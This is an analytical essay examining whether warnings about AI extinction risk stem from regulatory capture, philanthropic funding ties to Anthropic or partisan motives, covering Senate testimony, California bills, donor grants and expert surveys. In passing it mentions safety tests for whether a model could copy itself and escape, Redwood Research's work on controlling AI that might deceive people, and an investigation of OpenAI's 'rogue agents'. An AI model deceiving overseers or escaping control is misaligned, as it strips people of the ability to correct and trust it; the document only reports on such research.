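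Ng had helped to found Google's AI research team and, according to Business Insider, had taught Altman at Stanford, so he knew many of the people involved. But he did not say which companies he meant, and cited no document or conversation as evidence. Business Insider (2023) took him to mean leaders such as Hassabis and Altman. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which counts against the idea that big technology companies were behind the warnings. LeCun, who agreed with Ng about the companies, thought that Hinton and Bengio were helping them only "inadvertently". Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, similarly told TheWrap that people who warned of doom might be aiding big companies "unintentionally".

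The companies also wanted different things. Meta was publishing its models and opposed limits on doing so. Microsoft could gain from either open or closed models. According to a study of the politics of open AI, quoted in a reader's comment under Obsolete's article, its subsidiary GitHub wanted exemptions for open source, while its partner OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should stay closed. Ng's accusation is therefore most plausible for a company that sells access to a closed model and fears a free alternative.

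Vance and Cruz gave the argument a wider political audience. Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a sensible precaution whether or not the company is sincere. Cruz was more dismissive than suspicious at a Senate hearing that May, complaining that many people in the industry had "foolishly" supported paternalistic rules, which implies that they had misjudged their own interests.

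On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media quoted Clark's description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and reported that he wanted companies to be open about what they were building.

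Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company. Amodei rejected the claims and stressed how much he had in common with Vance (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In his statement, part of which Crypto News Navigator reposted, he wrote that Anthropic and the administration wanted "the same thing", for AI to benefit Americans and for America to keep its lead.

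A company that hopes to capture its regulators needs them to be friendly, and Clark's essay antagonized Sacks, the official in charge of AI policy. Amodei's conciliatory reply suggests that he saw this as a problem. But Sacks was complaining about state governments, where Anthropic had just had some success, so the state laws it supported are a better test of his claim than its relations with the White House.

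### What Altman asked the Senate for

Altman's testimony of 16 May 2023 is the best evidence for regulatory capture. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he suggested licences and tests for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some part of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us", and to name the rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. The agency would also set safety tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit the results.

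He also tried to limit who would need a licence. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he was thinking of later models that approached AGI, not current ones. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the law should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models. He said the simplest threshold would be the amount of computing power that went into a model, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. GeekWire (2023) reported his view that oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

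These exemptions weaken the charge but don't disprove it. OpenAI had little to fear from a hobbyist or a university laboratory. It had more to fear from the next company rich enough to cross the threshold, or from one like Meta that might give away a model as good as OpenAI's, and Altman's plan would have required both to get a licence. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but the head of a company has other reasons to want it to succeed.

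However, Altman hardly used extinction to argue for the licences. He had left it out of his own list of concerns, and Kennedy was the one who spoke of everyone dying. Two weeks later Altman signed the statement on extinction, which did not ask for licences. A lobbyist trying to frighten Congress into creating a cartel would have argued that licences were needed to prevent extinction.

IBM disagreed at the same hearing. Christina Montgomery, its head of privacy and trust, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether America needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." IBM was an old and very large company with plenty of lawyers, so size alone did not make a company want licences.

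Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) summarises him as saying that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked him a narrower question. According to a machine-made transcript on Coconote, Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process run by the government. Almost anyone in business would object to a process described that way.

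Even so, Altman's change of mind about prior approval was important. In 2023 he had proposed it, in the form of a licence that a model would need before release. By 2025 he was unenthusiastic even about voluntary standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked Altman and three other witnesses whether the government's standards institute should set standards for AI. The other three said yes, while Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he suggested the industry could work out the right standards itself.

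He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk, and said, "Of course there will be rules." Fortune (2025) noted that the hearing was about beating China, and that OpenAI had just announced a plan to build data centres abroad.

If Altman asked for licences in 2023 to protect OpenAI from competitors, he had more reason to want them in 2025, when ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users and free Chinese and American models were catching up. The political mood had changed more than OpenAI's interest in keeping rivals out. Senators of both parties had wanted an agency in 2023, but by 2025 Cruz was in the chair and the president was removing AI rules. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, on the newsletter thezvi, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".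 This explains both hearings better than a long-term plan to capture a regulator. It also suggests that supporting strict rules in 2023 carried little risk for OpenAI, since Congress had no bill before it to create the agency.

### What the labs did about actual laws

A company's position on a particular bill is more informative than its general support for regulation, because the bill may pass. A company can ask for no rules, weak rules, or strict rules that it can afford and its competitors cannot. Only the last request would fit Ng and Sacks's accusation.

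| Date | Company | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | European rules that did not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk in itself |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | American licences for the most capable models |
| May 2023 | IBM | Rules for risky uses, and no new agency |
| 2024 | Google, OpenAI and Meta | The defeat of California's SB 1047 |
| 2024 | Anthropic | A narrower SB 1047, which it then cautiously favoured |
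| May 2025 | OpenAI | Light rules, and no heavy-handed approval before release |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | The passage of California's SB 53 |

OpenAI did ordinary lobbying for lighter rules in Europe before it publicly asked for licences in America. In September 2022, it sent EU officials a paper, later obtained by TIME, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, the regulation closest to becoming law, which puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems.

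SB 1047 was the clearest test of whether AI companies' leaders gave their warnings to obtain regulation. Obsolete calls the bill the first real attempt to impose binding AI safety rules in the United States. Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to take precautions against catastrophe, and could have been sued if they did not. If regulation was the leaders' aim, they should have welcomed a bill that applied to rich companies and addressed the kind of danger they had warned about. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

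A company could oppose liability, which lets people sue it, and still want licences, which keep competitors out, so opposition to SB 1047 does not rule out a wish for regulatory capture. But eight months later, when licensing was under discussion, OpenAI also opposed prior approval.

Anthropic, by contrast, first asked for changes to the bill, such as removing a new state agency and some of the state's powers to act before harm occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company trying to capture a regulator would be unlikely to ask the state not to create one. But Anthropic did use its influence to weaken a safety bill, which disappointed people who shared its fears.

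The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before Sacks's attack. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so it could comply easily, much as London's weavers could with the cloth standard. But OpenAI and Google had similar policies, and the heaviest duties applied only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so it is hard to see how the law could have shut out the start-ups Sacks was worried about.

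Sacks had a better argument about the combined effect of many state laws. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, told senators in May 2025 that conflicting state definitions and requirements would fall hardest on "newer entrants" like itself (US Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*). CoreWeave was lobbying too, and it described running clusters of 32,000 chips, so it is not a typical small business. But the problem is real, and it would exist whether states passed their laws out of fear of extinction or concern for privacy.

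The companies also spent money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI rules, especially at state level. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backed candidates in favour of AI safeguards. Brockman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and he could still have feared extinction while thinking that state laws were the wrong remedy. But he was paying to prevent regulation, the opposite of what we would expect from a leader of OpenAI if Ng's theory were right. Anthropic's gift fits the theory better, though a company that sincerely believed its warnings would also have had reason to make it.

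### The accusation from the left

Critics on the left would not find this lobbying surprising. They think the companies never wanted strict rules, and talked about extinction so that governments would neglect the harm AI products were already doing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with American cigarette companies in the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, instead talk about larger harms that haven't happened yet. He works for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, so he has long campaigned about the problems he believes the warnings pushed aside.

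Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly the order of events. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the May statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril also argues that Musk had used this sort of diversion before, when he promoted his hyperloop transport system in 2013 to block a high-speed railway in California.

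This sequence could show that the warnings helped the companies, but it isn't evidence that anyone gave them for that purpose. The tobacco comparison is weakest here, because he has no equivalent of the 1953 meeting. He admits that the AI executives probably didn't secretly agree on a strategy. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how powerful the story was and used it, which is the timing version of the charge.

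The AI Act also fits his account poorly. Its final version placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including checking them for large-scale risks. Legislators added rules about future dangers without giving up those about discrimination. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, similarly find that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction support many of the same policies.

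### A Democratic campaign?

Some Republicans make the separate accusation that the alarm serves the Democratic Party. Cruz told the 2025 hearing that President Biden's executive order on AI had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" to prepare the ground for audits and official approval. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he called AI a "sleeper issue" in the 2024 election because the Democrats favoured European-style rules. Sacks and his co-hosts went further in September 2026, calling the new wave of warnings a psyop timed for the elections.

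Democrats have used the danger to argue for regulation, and such warnings are useful to a party that favours it. But the danger does not appear to have been only a Democratic concern at the 2023 hearing. Graham, a Republican, compared AI with nuclear power and pressed IBM to accept an agency that could put companies out of business. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and three Democrats among the senators who supported a federal AI agency.

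The accusation that the fear was Democratic propaganda also doesn't fit well with who gave the warnings. Musk, the most famous person to give them, had been doing so for a decade, and he supported Trump in 2024 and became one of his most important allies. Cruz himself asked Musk on his podcast about the risk of "killer robots annihilating humanity".

Trump's position has also shifted. In September 2026 he called the danger a hoax. Reuters reported that by early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that America opposed "any form of robust regulation". He may have been responding to public opinion or to what officials had told him, so the change is not evidence that the warnings are true. But it does make it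 harder to treat concern about AI as one party's position.

### Before there was anything to capture

Hawley remarked in May 2023 that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the public had barely heard of the technology. Kayser-Bril's policy papers support his point. If officials in 2016 and 2021 did not consider the collapse of society a risk of AI, then the people who had been giving warnings for a decade or more had gained little political influence from them. Neither party had a position on superintelligence when Yudkowsky began to worry about it in 2001.

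Altman is the main exception, because he was already asking for regulation in 2015, when he was about to start a lab. A wish for favourable rules could have influenced when he and the other heads of labs spoke and what they proposed, particularly in 2023. It cannot explain why Wiener, Good or Yudkowsky became afraid, since nobody was offering to write rules for AI at the time.

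## Does philanthropic money decide who warns, and how loudly?

The Atkinses and Thiel, who paid for the earliest work, wanted superintelligence soon. Most of the large donors after 2014 feared it, and gave enough to pay for whole careers. Their donations could therefore have had a large effect on who gave warnings, even if everyone who warned was sincere.

### The main donors since 2015

Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 was on a larger scale than earlier gifts of its kind. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, became the field's main donor and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* put its giving so far at $7 billion for all causes, including global health and animal welfare. Most of that came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder,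 and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Tallinn kept giving, both directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises him on grants. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried became another large donor through the FTX Future Fund, which closed that year when FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt.

The table lists some grants to four non-profit organisations. Epoch AI measures progress in AI and lists the larger donations it has received in *Funders*. METR tests whether developers are at risk of losing control of their models, and announced its grant in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Redwood Research works on controlling AI that might deceive people. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports its grant. The Tarbell Center supports journalism about AI, and its figures come from a Chinese article, 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出*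 (2026).

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Coefficient | Epoch AI | $2.0 million |
| April 2023 | Coefficient | Epoch AI | $6.9 million |
| October 2024 | Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED | METR | About $17 million |
| November 2024 to July 2025 | Coefficient | Tarbell Center | $5.3 million in three grants |
| January 2025 | Tallinn | Epoch AI | $0.6 million |
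| April 2025 | Coefficient | Epoch AI | $8.5 million |
| November 2025 | Coefficient | Redwood Research | $36.6 million |
| May and October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Epoch AI | $0.6 million in two grants |
| October 2026 | Coefficient | Epoch AI | $22.7 million |

Coefficient has also paid for the Horizon fellowships, which place AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

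It is hard to say how much of the field depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. Longterm Wiki estimates that Coefficient provides about 60% of external funding for AI safety and has given over $336 million since 2014. The wiki isn't very reliable. It puts this sum at 12% of the more than $4 billion the couple has given away, but the correct share is about 8%. Its figures are also probably out of date, since the Redwood grant and Epoch's latest one together come to $59 million. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the couple's spending on AI safety in 2024 at between $50 million and $64 million, depending on what one counts.

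Some organisations depend almost completely on Coefficient. It gave $47.8 million, or 96%, of the about $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch gives a figure. Epoch also earns money from contracts, including with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but does not publish those amounts. METR has a much longer list of donors.

"External" funding excludes what the labs spend on their own safety researchers, and private donors provide a smaller share of the total once we count public money. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis posted on LessWrong, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors had put about $268 million into safety start-ups. One couple probably pays for around half of the work at independent non-profits, but a much smaller share of all AI safety research.

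### Did donors choose worried people, or make people worry?

If donors simply choose people who already fear AI, those people should give the same warning before their first grant as after their last. Rejected applicants should also be less worried, on average, than successful ones.

Donors might instead put pressure on the people they fund, even without meaning to. A researcher who needs next year's grant may leave out a reassuring result or choose a more alarming title. If this happens often, recipients are likely to give stronger warnings after the money arrives, and weaker ones when a donor leaves or loses interest. They are also likely to avoid subjects that embarrass the donor.

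FTX's bankruptcy partly tested whether the warnings depended on philanthropic money. The Future Fund had funded many organisations, writers and individual projects, and it disappeared within a year of its launch. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) concluded that its grants had made the movement larger and more influential, but that the community was "still going strong" without them. Hundreds of people signed the statement on extinction six months after the bankruptcy, when pleasing Bankman-Fried was no longer a reason to warn.

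The test is weak, though, because people who lost an FTX grant could apply to Coefficient or Tallinn, donors who also feared AI. The bankruptcy reduced the money available without changing what donors wanted to hear. ChatGPT also came out the same month and gave people a new reason to worry. A better test would need a large donor to change its mind about the danger while its grantees had no other funder to turn to, and so far that hasn't happened.

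Epoch is some evidence that donors don't pressure the groups they fund to sound worried about AI. It gets 96% of its donations from Coefficient, which is worried about AI, so it has a strong incentive to sound worried too. Yet Epoch says that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that it takes no side. It accepts that some of its research may speed AI up, and it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Coefficient still gave it more than ever in October 2026. However, Epoch may be useful to Coefficient because it looks neutral, and its example is weak evidence about groups that exist to campaign.

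Coefficient has also funded at least one prominent sceptic. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* reproduces the record of an $863,143 grant for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts most forecasts about superintelligence. His team was to build a test of whether AI can do AI research. The test could produce reassuring results as easily as alarming ones. One grant, about a fortieth the size of Redwood's, doesn't show that sceptics and worried researchers have an equal chance of funding.

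There is better evidence that funding depended on political leaning. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, was for a time reluctant to fund AI policy work by people on the right, and later agreed to consider more of it case by case. One participant in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that such an important donor should be open about its limits, so that people did not plan careers around money they would never get. Conservatives who worried about extinction were less likely to be paid to work on it, and the movement looked more left-wing than it might have otherwise. That probably made it easier for Sacks and Cruz to present the warnings as a Democratic project.

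The same participant was careful not to criticise the policy, explaining that "it's generally not cool to criticize donors" for refusing to fund work that conflicts with their values. This courtesy is reasonable, but it can protect a donor from criticism in a field that depends on that donor's money. People in the movement do criticise their donors, as this discussion shows, but they may do it less often or more gently than they would if there were ten donors of the same size. This pressure affects what people say about the donor, and it is not evidence that anyone exaggerated the danger of AI.

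Critics have not produced an email or grant agreement in which a donor asked for a louder warning, or a former grantee who says they exaggerated the danger to keep a grant. Donor pressure is rarely documented, so the lack of such records is only moderate evidence against it. But the movement has been through a bankruptcy and several bitter quarrels, and some of its former members are now hostile to it. If donors had often asked grantees to sound more alarmed, someone would probably have said so by now.

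### Can a grant produce a sincere belief?

Money can have effects beyond selection and pressure. Ahmed and colleagues from Princeton's technology policy centre (Princeton CITP) begin their paper with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the movement's forums and then chooses a career in AI. They trace how the community spreads its ideas through career advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

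Donors may have paid for the student group, the career adviser and the prize that influenced this student before the grant application. If so, they helped to create the fear they later rewarded, rather than merely selecting someone who already had it. The fear is still real, and nobody needed to lie or feel pressure. Universities, churches and political parties recruit people in much the same way, and it doesn't make the beliefs false, but it does make a young researcher's sincerity weak evidence that donors had no influence.

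Philanthropic funding also makes the number of people who warn weaker evidence, because some of them may have learned the fear in the same reading groups instead of reaching it independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers who feared extinction built an intellectual world outside the universities, escaping some of academia's bad habits and perhaps losing some of its strengths. Donors made it possible for these researchers to work without one of those strengths, having colleagues nearby who think they are wrong.

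Still, the study set out to describe the community and did not measure how many people would have held the same opinions without the money. There are signs that researchers don't simply follow grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, while in governance research the money came before the publications. This comparison leaves out interpretability researchers employed by AI labs, so the true gap may be smaller. It also concerns which topics people study rather than how frightened they are.

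### Do Anthropic's shares pay for the warnings?

In September 2026, about five days after Coxon's resignation became news, Kevin Bass, an American blogger who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), made a more specific accusation. He said he had audited Anthropic's finances and called for Congress to investigate. His post reached millions of people, and LeCun reposted it.

Bass argues that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, which pays for most of the AI safety movement. In his account, when Anthropic's value rises, the safety groups have more money for warnings, which bring attention to Anthropic and create demand for evaluators such as METR. Amodei had proposed METR as an independent judge of AI models, but Bass concludes that it is "on Anthropic's payroll". Some of the connections he describes are real, but several important ones are missing or uncertain.

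| Bass's claim | What other records show |
|---|---|
| The shares were worth $500 million early in 2025 | *Forbes* made the same estimate |
| They were worth over $7.7 billion about 16 months later | This is the most they could have been worth |
| Good Ventures holds them | A non-profit holds them, but the couple won't say which |
| They are most of the foundation's portfolio | Slightly under half, even at the highest value |
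| METR depends on this money | METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient |
| The same donors pay for the Tarbell Center | Coefficient gave it about $5.3 million |

The $7.7 billion figure comes from multiplying Moskovitz's stake of just under 0.8% by Anthropic's valuation of about $965 billion in May 2026. 爱范儿 called it a theoretical upper limit. The calculation assumes that his percentage had not changed, but it would have fallen each time Anthropic issued shares to other investors unless he bought more.

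Nobody outside seems to know for certain where the shares are. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, the *New York Times* reported that the couple had moved them to a non-profit early in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, and that their spokesman declined to name the organization. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reposts part of the article. Tax records cannot settle the question yet, because the latest filing in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer.

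The same filing makes Bass's claim about the portfolio doubtful. The foundation already had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024. If those had kept their value, adding $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares would make the shares 49% of the total. At the early 2025 estimate of $500 million, they would have been about 6%. The shares could also easily be held outside the foundation, since the couple use other channels too. The foundation made $1.63 billion in charitable payments from mid-2013 to June 2024. Even allowing for gifts after June 2024, that is far less than the more than $4 billion Longterm Wiki says the couple have given since 2011.

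Bass's link between this money and METR is weaker still. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. The list isn't complete, and some of the money comes from pooled funds whose donors outsiders cannot easily trace. Open Philanthropy also appears to have given about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated, but that was years before the couple moved their shares.

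To fill the gap, Bass pointed to large payments by the National Philanthropic Trust in a single year, including $78.8 million to the charity Founders Pledge, $61.7 million to the research organisation RAND and $14.4 million to FAR AI, a safety group. He described these as part of METR's network. The trust holds charitable accounts for many donors and made more than 22,000 grants that year, so a payment from it doesn't show whose money it was. RAND worked with METR on the project the Audacious Project funded, but a grant to RAND is not income for METR.

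The Tarbell grants are real. Bass wrote that Tarbell "publishes AI Doom articles" in *The Verge*, *TIME* and other outlets, but those outlets' editors decide what to print. The selection effect could still apply here, because a grant for AI reporting gives an editor more articles about AI, and people who find the subject alarming may be more likely to seek one. The first of the three grants, $816,000 in November 2024, came before the couple moved their Anthropic shares.

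### Other ties to Anthropic

Bass could have made a stronger case by looking at other donors and at personal relationships. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, the three main private funders of AI safety between 2021 and 2022, all invested in Anthropic in its early years. METR names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, which connects it to an Anthropic investor, Tallinn, more directly than the link Bass described. Tallinn was afraid of AI ten years before Anthropic existed, so his shares can't explain his fear, though they could affect how he judges Anthropic.

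The personal ties are closer than the financial ones. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to direct its AI strategy, was also an unpaid adviser to METR. He is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. People also move between the organisations. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when he investigated an incident at OpenAI with two METR researchers, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

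In an earlier appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR was then willing to take money from lab employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as this made up less than half of its funding, and the labs gave it free use of their models. It has since stopped taking the employees' donations but still accepts the free use. Barnes had explained that METR was competing with the labs for staff and that a lack of money limited its hiring, so refusing these donations was probably a sacrifice. That is a good sign for its independence, though the labs still have some power over it because they can withdraw free access.

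Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that it serves Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Semafor. He argued that philanthropy should pay for safeguards because governments are slow and the labs shouldn't regulate themselves. This is a fair defence of funding the work with donations, but it leaves open whether the donors should own shares in a company that the work examines.

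### Louder warnings, or gentler treatment of Anthropic?

Bass claims that a donor's wealth depends heavily on Anthropic and assumes that the donor would therefore want more talk of extinction. Even if he is right about the wealth, a shareholder who cared only about the price would have at least as much reason to ask the movement to be quiet, because there was little sign that alarm raised Anthropic's valuation, and warnings can lead to limits and delays.

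Someone who owns a stake in one lab has a clearer reason to want that lab treated gently. People who depended on the owner's money might warn about AI in general but hesitate to call Anthropic reckless. They might criticise OpenAI more harshly for the same conduct, or recommend rules that Anthropic already follows. This bias would be harder to notice than exaggerated warnings, because it would consist mostly of what people did not say. It would also be more damaging, since the public relies on evaluators to learn which lab is being careless.

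Moskovitz's behaviour doesn't fit Bass's theory well. In the article that Jacobine reposted, he said that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and all its leading competitors "should slow down and stop racing". He said this as Anthropic was going public, when the shares' value mattered most to whichever non-profit held them. An investor trying to raise the price would be unlikely to choose that time to say the company was moving too fast, even though a general slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and calling for one is a small sacrifice compared with selling the shares.

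The movement's own press has also criticised Anthropic sharply. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that if Amodei was right about the danger, his plan to start with transparency laws and leave binding rules until later was "a negligently risky bet". We would not expect to see this criticism if the movement were protecting the company.

METR's work is harder to judge. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR had no complaints about how Anthropic had presented the available evidence, but recommended improvements to Anthropic's surveys of how staff use its models, such as larger samples and more precise answer options. This could be mild criticism of a mostly sound report, or a polite review of a lab whose cooperation METR needs. Outside experts could assess the evidence behind METR's reviews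 of several labs, with the names removed, and their conclusions could be compared with METR's to see whether it had been easier on Anthropic.

The financial connection that Bass described is likely to become much stronger. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees also plan to donate, but they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits another 5% of the company's shares to its own fund if shareholders approve, with more to follow if the company grows. The fund may make large donations to non-profits, though Anthropic says it will not use the shares for lobbying or political gifts.

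Some people inside effective altruism saw the problem before Bass did. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post from March 2026, raised the question of what would happen when an AI company's workforce became the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it. TNW argued that if the value of AI companies collapsed, perhaps because of a serious accident, the money for investigating them would shrink just when people needed it most.

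The movement has some experience of depending on one volatile fortune, that of FTX. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that bankruptcy proceedings took back some of the Future Fund's grants. It also quotes an assurance that this would not happen to gifts of shares that Anthropic's employees had legitimately earned. That assurance covers money a charity has already received, but the hope of future grants might still make the charity reluctant to criticise Anthropic. Once the employees can give, it will be possible to compare safety groups that accept their money with those, like METR, that refuse it.

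## Do people with nothing to gain, or something to lose, give the same warning?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not need a grant from Moskovitz or Tallinn when they began to warn of extinction in spring 2023. Five years earlier they had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both had once thought Legg's forecast of human-level AI was crazy. Donors can promote people who are already worried, but donors' money doesn't easily explain why the two changed their minds late in their careers.

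### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton was pessimistic about how people would use AI long before he feared AI itself. In 2015, according to *The New Yorker*, he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

By early 2023 he had become much more worried, for a technical reason. He had long assumed that computers would learn better the more closely they imitated the brain. But the newest language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain and still held far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested that their way of learning might be better. Thousands of identical copies of a model can also each be trained on different material and then average the changes to their connections, so every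 copy gains what any of them has learned, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recalls that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away, and puts his estimate of the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He did not give up a great deal by leaving. He was 75, gave his age as one reason for going, and had sold a small company to Google for $44 million ten years earlier. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, which someone trying to make a name as a whistleblower would probably have left out.

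Since then he has won a Nobel Prize for his earlier work and gained a much larger audience. He has also invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models, so strict rules on AI could cost him money. None of this gives him an obvious reason to exaggerate, except the attention, and he already had more attention than most scientists ever get.

Bengio kept his university post but redirected his research towards safety. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, and two months later he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote his 2023 estimate of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". They work for Yudkowsky's institute and cite Bengio in support of a ban.

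His funding helps test whether grants produce warnings. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for research on AI safety, but he did not become prominent for his warnings until 2023, after ChatGPT was released. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Because he now runs an organisation that depends on people who fear AI, his statements from 2023 are better evidence of an independent opinion than anything he has said since.

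LeCun, who shared the prize, saw the same models and was not persuaded. Hinton and Bengio's change of mind shows that experts could come to fear AI without being paid to, but it doesn't show which of the three is right.

### What researchers said anonymously

Famous scientists may be unusual, but surveys also reach people journalists wouldn't ask. The best-known survey took place in the autumn of 2023. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, contacted about 18,500 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered payment for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) answered.

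AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways. Different groups, chosen at random, answered the first three questions in the table. For the fourth, AI Impacts told participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

| What researchers gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
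|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16% |
| The same outcome, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

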